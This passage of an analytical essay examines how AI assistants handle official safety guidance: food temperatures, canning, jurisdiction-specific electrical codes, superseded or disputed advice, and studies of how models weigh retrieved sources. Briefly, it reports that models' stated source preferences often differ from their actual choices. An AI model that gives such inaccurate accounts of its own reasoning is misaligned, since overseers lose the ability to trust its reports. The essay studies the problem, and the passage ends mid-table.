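DISCERN scores answers on clarity, balance and openness about sources, not on whether they are true, so a well-organised answer with the wrong temperature could still do well. Demirsoy and Dikici acknowledge this limitation in their methods, though they call the chatbots' answers "accurate" in their abstract. The study is better evidence that people may struggle to read the answers than that the answers are right.

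Other studies tested different tasks. In *Does ChatGPT Get Food Safety?*, Verburg-Hamlett (2024) of the University of Idaho had ChatGPT write documents for food businesses and graded them. The sequel, *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?*, came out in February 2026 but used a 2024 model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 82% on a supplier questionnaire and 86% on a pest-control plan, though the plan put bait stations indoors, where a food plant should use only live traps. *Cooking Up Risks* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used US Food and Drug Administration guidance to test whether newer models refuse malicious requests about food, not whether they give cooks the right temperature.

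Extension services have warned about AI-generated canning recipes, but published tests of these recipes are hard to find, if any exist. OSU Extension's *July 2026 FCS Newsletter* (2026) cautions that AI-generated recipes look tempting and that small changes in acidity, processing time or jar size can make food unsafe. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show how often current assistants produce unsafe recipes. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o and may simply repeat the tested recipe when asked for one, though they might do worse when the cook wants it less sour.

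### When an assistant can adapt the advice

In deciding whether to depart from the official figure, the cook's ability to measure the result is a better guide than the model's confidence. With chicken, a probe and a clock measure nearly all the inputs to the formula. An assistant can start with 165°F, explain why lower temperatures also work, and help a cook who wants to use one. It should ask about the thermometer, the cut, the cooking method and the people eating, and then recommend a hold time well beyond the minimum. If the cook can't answer, or just wants to know whether dinner is ready, 165°F is the better advice.

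A cook who is canning food can't tell how hot the middle of a sealed jar gets, and a mistake can kill. The threshold for departing from official guidance is therefore so high that a model's general knowledge will hardly ever meet it. The assistant can still explain why the recipe calls for lemon juice or a pressure canner, which may make people more willing to follow it. But it should not change the acid, jar size or processing time, except to adjust for altitude using the tested table. It can offer seasoning changes for the cook to make after opening the jar.

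Experiments could settle much of the disagreement about chicken. Researchers could give some home cooks an assistant that follows the chart and others one that weighs the evidence, and put a small temperature recorder in the coldest part of each bird. Dividing the time spent at each temperature by *D* for that temperature, then adding up the results, would give the log reduction each cook achieved. The researchers could then count how many cooks fell short of a 7-log reduction and ask the families whether the chicken was dry, neither of which they could learn by counting how often the assistant repeated "165°F".

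For canning, a laboratory could ask current assistants for a few hundred recipes, including requests to cut the vinegar or use bigger jars. It could first measure the pH of each batch, which is cheap, and put probes in the jars only for recipes that passed. If even a handful of the recipes were low-acid salsas with boiling-water instructions, that would be reason enough to hold assistants to tested canning recipes. If cooks who learned about holding times undercooked no more chicken than cooks who got only the chart, developers would have a good reason to let assistants explain holding times more freely.

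## Whether an assistant can tell which rule applies: household wiring

The official cooking temperature for chicken is the same across the United States, but the rules for kitchen electrical outlets depend on the town, the date of the building permit and sometimes the type of building. Most wiring rules are also binding. An assistant has to find out which rules apply before it can follow them or weigh them as evidence.

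### How a wiring rule becomes law

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) revises the National Electrical Code (NEC) every three years, and anyone can propose a change. The latest edition drew 3,933 proposals, followed by two rounds of revisions and 1,800 public comments, according to *Top 25 Changes to the 2026 National Electrical Code* in the trade magazine EC&M.

Governments then adopt the new edition of this model code at different speeds. Eaton, which makes electrical equipment, lists the 2023 edition as in force in 20 states on 1 October 2025, the 2020 edition in 19, the 2017 edition in five and the 2008 edition in two. The other four presumably leave the choice to cities and counties. Massachusetts moved to the 2026 edition in April 2026, according to ICC NTA's *New Massachusetts Electrical Code in Effect* (2026), and Texas did so in September.

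Governments often amend the code when they adopt it. The City of Fort Worth's *2026 NEC Amendments Draft*, which also covers permits and licences, is 23 pages long. Many local changes concern ground-fault circuit interrupters (GFCIs). A GFCI cuts the power when less current returns from an appliance than flows to it, because the missing current may be passing through a person. In February 2026, Tyler, also in Texas, stopped requiring GFCIs for electric ranges and certain other large appliances (City of Tyler, 2026).

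Officials then have to apply the text to real houses. Under the 2023 NEC, outlets in a Minnesota kitchen need GFCI protection. But according to the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *2023 NEC Changes* (2025), if an appliance turns out to be incompatible with that protection after the inspection, the state lets the homeowner report the problem to a manufacturers' association and then remove the protection. Someone who had read only the NEC would not know about this exception.

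The United Kingdom has fewer versions to choose from because BS 7671 is the wiring standard throughout. Under Part P of England's Building Regulations, a householder who adds a new circuit must notify building control or use a registered electrician who can certify the work, but replacing a socket usually requires neither. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own building regulations, so an assistant still needs to know which part of the UK the house is in.

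### One refrigerator outlet in two places

Suppose it is December 2026 and the owner of a detached house wants a new outlet for a refrigerator. The outlet will go on a kitchen wall, well away from the countertop and more than six feet from the sink. The owner asks an assistant whether it needs GFCI protection.

| Step | Austin, Texas | Cary, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Edition in force | 2026 | 2017 for one- and two-family houses |
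| Kitchen outlets the GFCI rule covers | All ordinary outlets | Those that serve the countertop, with a separate rule for outlets near a sink |
| Amendments to check | A state exception for some outdoor outlets, and the city's own changes | State changes, including one to the GFCI rule for garages |
| Permit | An owner doing the work needs a homestead permit | The permit date decides which edition applies |
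| Does this outlet need a GFCI? | Yes | No |

The answers differ because earlier editions limited the kitchen rule to outlets that "serve the countertop surfaces", and the 2023 edition dropped that condition. The 2026 edition seems to have kept the broader rule. Independent Electrical Contractors' *National Electrical Code® 2026 Changes to Chapter Two* describes the changes to the GFCI section as clarifications, plus new rules for heating and cooling equipment.

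The edition in force is harder to find than the table suggests. In Texas, three legal sources give three different editions. Counsel Stack's *Texas Statutes* reproduces a state law that adopts the NEC for cities "as it existed on May 1, 2001", which would be the 1999 edition. Justia's *Texas Administrative Code*, a March 2025 copy of the state's regulations, gives the 2023 edition. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Electricians News Articles* announces the 2026 edition. An assistant with a search tool could base its answer on any of these and cite a real source.

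Which rule applies also depends on the date. Under Houston Permitting Center's *2026 National Electrical Code Effective September 1, 2026*, the new edition applies to permit applications submitted on or after that day. In *2026 City of Austin Electrical Code Amendments*, Austin's building department proposed adopting the 2026 edition with fewer local amendments. The assistant should check the final ordinance in case it changes the kitchen rule.

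North Carolina's official pages are easy to misread. The North Carolina Office of State Fire Marshal's *State Electrical Code and Interpretations* labels the 2020 edition "Current Code" and gives 31 October 2021 as the end date for the 2017 edition, but a bracketed note excludes one- and two-family dwellings from the 2020 edition. The Town of Cary's *NC Building Codes* makes clear that houses there still come under the 2017 edition.

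The state had planned to bring in the 2023 edition on 1 January 2025. The legislature postponed it to July 2025 and then, in a relief law after Hurricane Helene, until after 1 March 2027. A model that had learned only the original date would wrongly treat the 2023 edition as having been in force in Cary for almost two years. Owners in Cary can already choose the newer code by marking it on their plans, in which case the refrigerator outlet would need a GFCI there too.

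The steps change again if the owner is just replacing a worn-out outlet. Old outlets can generally stay, but the NEC requires a replacement to have GFCI protection wherever a new outlet in the same spot would need it. The City of Austin doesn't require a permit for replacing an ordinary outlet, but the new outlet still has to meet the code. In North Carolina, a state amendment in *North Carolina Electrical Code, 2017 Edition* generally requires arc-fault protection, which detects dangerous sparking, for replacement outlets in any room on the code's arc-fault list. An assistant could correctly tell an owner in Cary that a replacement outlet doesn't need a GFCI, but the outlet could still be illegal because it lacks arc-fault protection.

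If the assistant gives Cary's answer to the owner in Austin, the new outlet will break the law. Giving Austin's answer in Cary breaks no law, because Cary allows extra protection. But the assistant can't apply the newest edition everywhere, because it conflicts with older ones on kitchen islands. Older editions require most islands to have an outlet, and often allow it on the side, below the countertop. Since the 2023 edition, the outlet has been optional as long as there is wiring ready for one, and an outlet that serves the countertop can't be below it. An owner in Cary who followed the newest rule and left out the outlet could fail inspection, as could an owner in Austin who followed the old rule and put it on the side.

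An assistant that knows which edition of the NEC applies can still give the wrong answer, because the state may have amended it. Utah's amendments, reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, put the countertop condition back into the kitchen rule. They don't cover houses built under the International Residential Code, a separate model code with its own electrical rules. Utah kept the 2021 edition of that code when it moved most of its other building codes to their 2024 editions, according to ICC NTA's *Utah Adopts New I-Codes* (2026). So the assistant also needs to know which code covers the building.

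### Access to the text

Anyone with an account can read the NEC free on NFPA's website, but they can't copy or print the text in the free viewer. A search tool may therefore be unable to open the code and have to rely on what others have published about it, such as agency summaries, manufacturers' articles and forum posts.

Even an official summary can mislead an assistant if it omits a state exception. The City of Harker Heights' *2026 National Electrical Code (NEC) Changes* (2026), training slides from another Texas city, warns that an exception for outdoor heating and cooling equipment will expire on 1 September 2026. The slides on outdoor outlets don't mention Texas's exception. An assistant that relied on them could tell a homeowner that a new air conditioner needs a GFCI when state law may not require one.

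Private bodies own the copyright in most model codes, and American courts have had to decide whether others can publish those codes once they become law. Two recent appeals depended on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied, and the effect on the owner's market.

In 2023 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled against NFPA and the other organizations that had sued Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that posts standards online. The court held that fair use protects non-commercial publication of standards that are part of the law, as the Reporters Committee's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* explains.

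On 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, applied similar reasoning to a business. ASTM, a standards body, had sued UpCodes, which runs a website of building codes, for posting ten ASTM standards. According to LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards* (2026), the judges found that three of the four factors favoured UpCodes and the fourth was unclear. ASTM publishes standards to tell industry about current best practice, while UpCodes publishes them to tell people what the law is. UpCodes also posts only the versions that governments have adopted, and ASTM has since updated nine of the ten standards.

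The Third Circuit's decision is preliminary, not a final judgment. The U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) says it upheld a lower court's refusal to grant a preliminary injunction that would have forced UpCodes to take the standards down while the case continued. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the judges confused UpCodes' stated mission with the actual purpose of its copying. Neither appeals court's rulings bind judges in Texas or North Carolina. Texas has an older precedent, *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress* (2002), in which the Fifth Circuit held that a man could post the model building code that two Texas towns had enacted as law.

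The reasoning in the UpCodes case fits retrieval better than training. An assistant that finds the edition in force in Cary and shows the owner the relevant paragraph is doing much the same thing as UpCodes, though its fair-use argument would be weaker for a new edition that no government had adopted yet. Training copies the text for a different purpose. The law firm Reed Smith warns in *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* that the decision is "not a green light for AI training", and Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, also expects the decision to be hard to apply to AI.

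Permission to train on the codes wouldn't solve the accuracy problem, because a model that had learned all seven editions since 2008 could still mix them up.

### How well models answer code questions

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization for the electricity industry, has tested AI models on more than 2,100 questions. Its 94 experts wrote the questions, which cover 35 topics, including power generation and transmission. The American Public Power Association reported the first results in December 2025, for models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leading models scored 83% to 86% on multiple-choice questions. When EPRI asked the same questions without listing possible answers, average accuracy fell by 27 percentage points, and the top models scored 46% to 71% on expert-level questions.

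Open-ended questions are a better guide here than multiple-choice ones, since a homeowner doesn't give the assistant four options. But the questions were about utilities, not houses, and developers have since released much stronger models. EPRI now updates its results in *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* as it tests new models, and it still reports lower accuracy on hard and open-ended questions.

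Web search raised scores by only 2% to 4% in the first round. EPRI Journal's *What EPRI's new domain-specific benchmark reveals about LLM reliability* advises utilities to check separately what a search tool retrieves, because a small average gain can hide cases where the tool found something misleading. The three Texas legal texts show how a search about home wiring could return misleading results.

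*Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation in the Hong Kong* (2026) is more recent and closer to building regulation. It tested 12 models on the city's fire safety code, with questions modelled on a professional exam. Proprietary models scored about 80% to 90% on multiple choice. On open-ended questions, experts rated the answers about 50% to 70% accurate, and most answers had major problems. Letting the models reason for longer made no significant difference. The study had little data and few experts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

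*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (2025) compares ways of finding the right passage within a building code. But finding the right passage in the 2023 edition doesn't help an owner whose house comes under the 2017 edition. The Hong Kong test avoided this problem by naming the code in advance. Published tests of whether an assistant can work out which edition and amendments apply are hard to find.

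Such a test would be fairly easy to build. Local inspectors could write the answers for a set of real addresses, permit dates and jobs. The questions would come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as the refrigerator outlet in Austin and in Cary, or an electric range in Tyler before and after the city changed its rule. The assistant would score a point only if it got both right. If every pair had opposite answers, an assistant that gave the same answer to both questions in a pair would get half the questions right but score no points.

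The test should also include questions that leave out the location, so the assistant should ask for it, and questions whose answer is the same everywhere, so it shouldn't need to. It should record which edition, amendments and source the assistant used, because a yes-or-no answer can be right by luck. Small errors also add up, since an assistant that gets each of five steps right 95% of the time will get all five right only 77% of the time if the errors are independent.

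### When the assistant doesn't know the place or the edition

An assistant can immediately tell anyone replacing an outlet to switch off the circuit and test that the outlet is dead before touching the wires, because this advice doesn't depend on location. It can then ask where the house is, what kind of building it is, and whether the outlet is new or a replacement.

If the assistant can't tell which edition of the code applies, it should look for an option that is legal under any edition likely to apply. For the refrigerator outlet, that means adding GFCI protection. The assistant should describe this as the cautious choice and explain that the law may not require it. In Eaton's October 2025 count, 26 of the 46 states with a listed edition were using one that still had the countertop condition, not counting local amendments. An assistant that told everyone "the code requires it" would have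 been wrong in many of those states.

Extra protection can also add risk. If a GFCI trips while nobody is home, it can shut off the pump that keeps a basement dry. *North Carolina Electrical Code, 2023 Edition* (2024), the state's postponed update, therefore requires an indicator light and a clear label for GFCIs that protect certain sump pumps, and exempts outlets reserved for sewage pumps. The assistant should ask what will be plugged in before recommending the stricter option.

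If the assistant knows the town but can't confirm which edition of the NEC applies, it should name the edition it is assuming and tell the owner to check with the local building department before starting work. EC&M's *Unpacking Key Revisions to the 2026 NEC* recommends NFPA's map for finding which edition a state uses. The map is a good starting point, but the owner still needs to ask about city amendments.

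Permit and licence rules usually differ from place to place, even within one state. The City of Austin's *Homeowners Permit* requires owners who do their own electrical work to get a homestead permit and pay a fee. A draft code from the City of Dallas would also require owners to file plans and pass a written or oral exam. When an assistant can't find the local rule, it should refer the owner to the building department, which they may need to contact for a permit anyway.

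## What to do when guidance is out of date or agencies disagree

Wiring codes have edition numbers, so an assistant can ask which edition applies, but most household safety advice has no edition number, and an old page can look just like a new one. An assistant that tries to give the official answer can go wrong because it learned advice that the agency has since replaced, the agency's advice lags behind the evidence, the facts changed very recently, or competent agencies disagree.

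### Pork: a figure the agency has replaced

Until 2011, the US Department of Agriculture told home cooks to heat pork chops and roasts to 160°F. On 24 May that year, it lowered the temperature to 145°F and added a three-minute rest, according to USDA's *Cooking Meat?* (2011). The department considers the two methods equally safe. In 2006, it had similarly lowered the temperature for poultry from 180°F to 165°F, according to Food Safety News.

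Both pork temperatures probably appear many times in a model's training data. If an assistant gives 160°F for a chop, the cook gets dry meat. Giving 145°F without the three-minute rest would be worse. USDA explains that the meat stays at its final temperature or gets hotter while it rests, which continues to kill bacteria. If pork behaves like beef in FSIS's tables, three minutes at 145°F leave roughly one *Salmonella* in 100,000 alive, while ten seconds leave about half. The change covered only whole cuts. Ground pork still needs 160°F, so an assistant can't treat every mention of "pork, 160°F" as out of date.

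Searching for the current chart solves this problem fairly easily. It is less clear how often models get it wrong without searching. The closest evidence is in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, for which Johnson and Gaissmaier tested 35 models in two rounds, in 2025 and 2026. They used all 142 recommendations on the website of the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on screening, counselling and preventive drugs. For each one, a model wrote a question as if from someone the recommendation covers, such as a 70-year-old man who has smoked and wonders about screening for an aneurysm. Another model judged whether the tested models' answers matched the recommendation.

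The best model in 2025 matched the task force's recommendations 66.9% of the time, and the best in 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, matched them 87.8% of the time. In most of the mismatches, the model hedged. The models seem to know the recommendations better than their advice suggests. When Johnson and Gaissmaier asked for the task force's letter grade instead, the two best models got 94.4% right. The questions encouraged some of the hedging by having imaginary users say they wanted only "non-binding, hypothetical advice". Removing that line cut the share of answers that hedged or urged more research from 85% to 51%.

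The study doesn't count superseded answers separately. Both rounds used the recommendations as they stood in May 2025, so if the task force revised one before the second round, a model that gave the new version would lose a point. A better test would use only advice that has changed, such as the pork temperature or the age for a first routine mammogram, which the task force lowered from 50 to 40 in 2024. It would sort the answers into current, superseded and neither, and run each question with and without web search.

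### Ipecac: advice that lagged behind the evidence

Web search would not have helped a parent who asked in 2000 about syrup of ipecac, which makes people vomit, because the advice at the time was wrong. According to Today, the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional society of American children's doctors, advised parents for more than 20 years to keep a one-ounce bottle at home and use it if a poison center told them to. Emptying a poisoned stomach quickly seemed like common sense. The academy is not a public body, but the government allowed shops to sell the syrup without a prescription.

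Doubts about ipecac had been growing for years. In 1997 the American and European societies of clinical toxicologists published a joint position statement on it. Minnesota Poison Control System's *Syrup of Ipecac Use in the Home* reports, citing that statement and later work, that clinical trials have not shown that the syrup improves outcomes. It still seemed possible that ipecac helped at home, where a parent could give it within minutes. But a November 2003 study by the toxicologist G. R. Bond found that home use neither reduced emergency department visits nor improved outcomes, according to Wellbery's *Tips from Other Journals*.

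The academy withdrew its advice the same month. It announced at its annual meeting that parents should no longer use ipecac routinely, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *What is the AAP's new policy on poison treatment in the home?* (2003). Besides lacking benefit, the syrup could cause long bouts of vomiting that interfered with other treatment, and could make a child drowsy, which doctors might mistake for the effect of a sedative. CBS News reported that poison centers had already been phasing out ipecac, and that scientific advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recommended in June that the agency end over-the-counter sales.

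In 2000, an assistant that followed the advice by default would have told parents to buy the syrup, while one that weighed the evidence might have noticed the toxicologists' statement. The threshold for departing from the advice was not very high, because a wrong answer could hurt a child either way. Referring parents to specialists by phone would have worked best, since the old advice already told them to call before using the syrup, and the specialists who answered were giving up its use. However, some parents skipped the call, and having a bottle at home made that easier.

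### Recalls: facts that change by the day

An official food recall notice can be out of date within days. In July 2024 Boar's Head, an American maker of deli meats, recalled about 200,000 pounds of liverwurst and other products that might contain *Listeria*. Four days later it added about seven million pounds to the recall. An assistant that relied on a saved copy of the first notice would have told people that most of the recalled meat was unaffected.

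The model's knowledge may include old recalls but not the latest one, so the assistant has to look up recall notices each time. In the United States, FSIS handles meat and poultry and the FDA handles most other food. A notice usually covers particular batches, so the assistant should ask for the brand, date and code on the package before comparing them with the notice.

Finding no recall notice doesn't prove that the food is safe, because the search may have missed one or the agency may not know about the problem yet. The assistant should tell the user when it checked and link to the agency's recall list. If it can't search, it should say so and suggest leaving the package unopened until the user has checked the list. General knowledge of microbiology adds almost nothing here because it can't show whether a particular package is contaminated.

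### Vaccines: a disputed change

Unlike the split over chicken temperatures, the dispute over American vaccine advice is also about who should decide and how.

For more than 60 years, a committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), reviewed the evidence on each vaccine and voted on recommendations. The director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then decided whether to adopt them. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026) describes how this process changed. In May 2025, Health Secretary Kennedy announced on X that the CDC would stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for children and pregnant women. In June, he removed all 17 members of the committee and began to appoint new ones.

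On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director approved a new childhood schedule without the usual committee process. It cut the number of diseases covered by routine recommendations from 18 to 11. Every vaccine is still on the schedule, but rotavirus vaccine, for example, moved from a recommendation for all infants to "shared clinical decision-making", in which parents decide with a clinician.

Federal officials gave three main reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026). The United States recommended more childhood doses than comparable countries did. Public trust and vaccination rates had fallen, and officials thought giving families more say might restore trust. They also argued that manufacturers have too little incentive to study side effects, and called for more placebo-controlled trials.

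Medical societies replied that the evidence had not changed. Andrew Racine, the AAP's president, called the decision arbitrary and "dangerous and unnecessary", according to Infection Control Today (2026). The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service found that the officials' assessment contained almost nothing about American health care and little about how common the diseases are in the United States. It was also unclear how the officials had chosen the comparison countries, which don't all agree with each other. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden made different decisions about rotavirus vaccine although they had similar amounts of the disease beforehand.

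Berg (2026) reports in *Pediatric vaccines* that the AAP published its own vaccine schedule on 26 January and that a dozen health organizations endorsed it. *Pediatric group breaks with CDC's revised vaccine schedule* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that at least 28 state health departments said they would follow the AAP's schedule instead of the CDC's. The AAP is a private society, but its schedule is also official guidance in any state that has adopted it.

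On 16 March a federal judge suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 committee members and the votes the new committee had taken. This mostly restored the recommendations of January 2025. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the government appealed only the part about the appointments. By the hearing on 6 October, the committee had not met since the ruling. In August, President Trump signed an order that recommends vaccinating all children against 11 diseases. *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026) presents the order as a way to give parents more choice. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2026) reminded reporters that the order can't legally change the CDC schedule.

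The newest federal document is therefore not in force. A model whose training text ended in February 2026 would have learned the January schedule as current, and one that searched for the latest government page in the autumn might have found the August order. Either could misinform a parent about what the CDC schedule recommends. A few points are unclear even to specialists. For example, one of the suspended votes was for clesrovimab, a new product that protects infants from a respiratory virus, and the Congressional Research Service couldn't tell whether that recommendation still stands.

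Nobody seems to have published a test of what assistants told parents during these months. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes an audit of five chatbots that included questions on vaccines and nutrition. But the researchers asked the questions in February 2025, before the changes, and designed them to push the chatbots towards misinformation.

### A government site that sends people to Grok

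The US government's site for its new food pyramid, realfood.gov, has an AI tool that runs on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Kyle Diamantas, who heads the FDA's food program, promoted it as a source of "clear and concise answers" for parents and consumers, according to STAT News' *We tested the government's official new AI nutrition tool*. Alyssa Moran, a nutrition researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, liked the idea of low-cost, tailored advice, but warned that such models tend to repeat stereotypes about weight. She thought they needed much more testing before the government promoted them. STAT reported that the tool's own answers were mixed on how trustworthy the new pyramid is.

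Other assistants should not count Grok's answers as official guidance just because people reach them through a government site. No official reviews an answer before the user reads it, and the next user may get a different answer. The published dietary guidelines are official guidance, but Grok's praise or criticism of the pyramid isn't.

### A procedure for doubtful guidance

The same checks work for all these cases. An assistant can stop as soon as the answer is clear.

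1. Check the date of the guidance, and whether anyone has replaced, withdrawn or suspended it. The assistant needs the version in force, which may not be the newest.
2. Check whether it binds the person asking. If it does, the assistant should tell them to comply.
3. Compare what other competent bodies recommend. A competent body has expertise in the subject and has reviewed the evidence itself. A dozen organizations that endorse the same schedule may have done far fewer than a dozen reviews.
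4. If those bodies disagree, ask whether each followed its usual review process.
5. If there is still doubt, report the disagreement with each side's main reason, and name the safer course.

The pork question is quick to answer because the 145°F figure is current, it is only advice, and no competent body seems to dispute it. For a recall, the assistant needs to do little more than run a live search at the first step. When towns use different editions of a code, the assistant needs to find out the user's location rather than weigh expert opinions.

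The fourth step provides weaker evidence than the others. The ipecac advice lasted two decades under the academy's normal procedures, and agencies have good reason to issue a recall warning without months of review. An agency that skips its usual process loses a chance to catch mistakes, which should lower an assistant's confidence in the guidance, but the guidance could still be right.

### Two cases

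Suppose one parent asks in the summer of 2003 whether to keep ipecac in the house, and another asks in October 2026 whether a healthy two-month-old should get the rotavirus vaccine.

| Check | Ipecac, summer 2003 | Rotavirus vaccine, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Old advice, still in force | Recommendation for all infants in force, January 2026 change suspended |
| Binding on the parent? | No | No, though laws on insurance and pharmacists refer to CDC advice |
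| Other bodies | Toxicologists doubt the benefit, and FDA advisers want to end open sales | The AAP and many states recommend it for all infants, while other countries differ |
| Usual process? | Apparently, on both sides | Yes for the version in force, no for the suspended change |
| Answer | Don't rely on ipecac, and phone the poison center before giving anything | The vaccine is recommended, so arrange it with the child's doctor soon |

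When experts disagree, the advice they agree on is often the most useful to pass on. In the ipecac case, general caution doesn't identify the safer course, because making a child vomit and not doing so can both look careful. But both sides agreed that a parent should phone a poison center first, so the assistant could begin with that and then mention the doubts about ipecac.

The two versions of the vaccine schedule also overlap, since both let the baby have the rotavirus vaccine and both involve a clinician. The assistant should say that the recommendation in force covers all infants, that the AAP agrees, and that federal health officials tried to leave the decision to parents and their doctors. It can give the officials' reasons in a sentence or two. It should also explain that rotavirus can cause severe diarrhoea and dehydration in small children, and that the vaccine carries a small risk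 of bowel obstruction.

Babies need the first dose before they are 15 weeks old, so a parent who waits for the courts may lose the option. For a healthy infant, the safer course is to have the vaccine on time unless the doctor finds a reason against it.

### Who decides which bodies count

A critic can object that this procedure gives too much power to whoever decides which bodies are competent. A developer could leave the CDC off the list because it distrusted Kennedy, or leave off the pediatricians because it wanted favours from his government. The model might also make the choice itself, and choose differently in each conversation. The fourth step also favours established institutions, because it treats their usual process as the standard. Someone who thinks the old vaccine committee deserved to lose the public's trust will not accept its procedures as a neutral test.

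Part of this objection applies to any policy. An assistant told to "follow the government" in October 2026 would still have to choose between the restored CDC schedule, a presidential order and perhaps a state health department. OpenAI's instruction to use "reliable sources" leaves the same choice open. If every assistant followed whichever agency was legally responsible for the subject, developers would have less discretion, but the assistants would have no defence against the bad authorities Lackey worries about.

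Developers can limit their own discretion, though, by drawing up the list for each subject before a dispute starts, publishing it, and recording every change with a reason. The criteria should not depend on what a body recommends. Reasonable criteria include legal responsibility for the subject, a published review of the evidence, named reviewers who disclose their interests, and a record of correcting mistakes. The AAP would qualify for the list on children's medicine, but its slowness over ipecac is a good reason not to let it settle every question in that field.

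Outsiders could test an assistant for bias by giving it an invented dispute in which an agency adds a vaccine to the schedule without consulting its committee, and medical societies object. They would then compare the answer with one about an agency that removes a vaccine in the same way. If the assistant called the missing review a serious problem in only one case, its answers would probably depend on what the agency decided rather than how it decided.

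A further safeguard is to require the assistant to state the official guidance in force, even when it also reports criticism. The developer's list could then add other views to the reply but couldn't hide the agency's. A parent asking in 2000 would still have heard the official advice on ipecac, but along with the toxicologists' doubts about it.

The developer would still have to decide which disagreements the assistant should mention. Almost every piece of safety advice has critics, and reporting every objection would make settled questions look controversial. Requiring a published review of the evidence helps limit how many are included. Under that requirement, the assistant would tell the cook with the chicken about the British advice on holding times, but not about claims from a barbecue forum. The requirement can't settle every case. Because a few companies make these decisions for hundreds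 of millions of people, they should publish the list and the test results so that others can check them.

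## How models choose between a retrieved source and their own knowledge

A list of trusted bodies is useful only if the model answers from their pages. When a search returns pages that disagree, such as an agency's chart and a recipe blog, the model may follow the blog. It may also have the right page and still answer from its own knowledge. Researchers call both cases knowledge conflicts. Most of their tests use invented people or film trivia, so applying the results to food and electrical safety takes some inference.

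### When retrieved sources disagree

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether a model's answer depends on who published a fact. They made up both the facts and the publishers so that nothing the models had learned in training could influence the result. They created 7,440 pairs of tables describing 373 fictional people, buildings, organizations and other things. The tables in each pair differed in only one value, such as a date of birth.

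They then attached fictional sources to the tables. Some were government agencies, such as the civil registry of an invented town, and others were newspapers, named individuals or social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. Thirteen open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, had to choose between the two values, labelled A and B. The measure of a model's preference was

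source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources),

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to A when B is the only alternative. Suppose a model gives A a 55% chance when neither table has a source, and 70% when A comes from an agency and B from a newspaper. The sources have then added 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes any reason the model had for leaning towards A anyway. Each pair also appeared in both orders, because models tend to favour an option for its position.

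All thirteen models favoured a table with a source over one without. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, with individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers, while a person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

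Repeating a lower-ranked source was enough to make models prefer it. When they saw one government table and two identical tables from different social media users, every model switched to the social media answer, and the average preference shifted by 34 points. The shift was almost as large, at 30 points, when both copies came from the same user, but only 6 points when a single table was attributed to two users. The models responded to the repeated text and hardly at all to a second user's agreement, which might have been a reasonable basis for switching.

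Safety advice is often copied. A search that returns USDA's current page on pork chops and four recipes with the old 160°F figure creates a similar conflict, except that the repeated advice is the outdated advice.

When neither table had a source, the models had no basis for choosing between them. Schuster and colleagues offered "Can't be answered" as a third option, but seven of the thirteen models gave it an average probability below 3%, and only one, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, gave it more than half. An assistant that has found two editions of a wiring rule also has no basis for choosing between them if it hasn't been told where the house is.

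An invented agency has no history, so its reputation can't affect the results, but this limits what the experiment can show about real agencies. Models associate a real agency's name with what their training text said about it, including its mistakes and political fights. A model might rank government above newspapers in general and still discount the CDC's January 2026 vaccine schedule because so many doctors had criticised it. The experiment also can't show how a model would choose between two agencies, or between an agency and a medical journal. Because both values in each pair were equally plausible, neither choice was correct, so the study measured which sources influenced the models but not whether the models were right to follow them.

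Developers can't rely on a model's own account of which sources it trusts. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and actual preferences in 195 combinations of model and source. In 38 of them, the model said it favoured one kind of source but clearly favoured the other when it had to choose between facts.

### When a page contradicts the model

Earlier studies of this second conflict seemed to contradict each other. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) recounts that models in one study kept their own answer about 47% of the time when a document contradicted it, while models in another followed the document about 96% of the time. The first study had swapped a name in an otherwise genuine passage, so the rest of the passage still pointed to the original answer. The second used fluent new passages without such clues.

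Jeripity Venkata then ran a larger test on five models, with 450 factual questions such as who directed a particular film. Each question came with a one-sentence document that gave a false answer. In one version the model saw the document with the question, and in another it answered first and saw the document in the next turn. In a smaller run of 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models which source to use. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false document.

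| Model | Document and question together | Model had already answered | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
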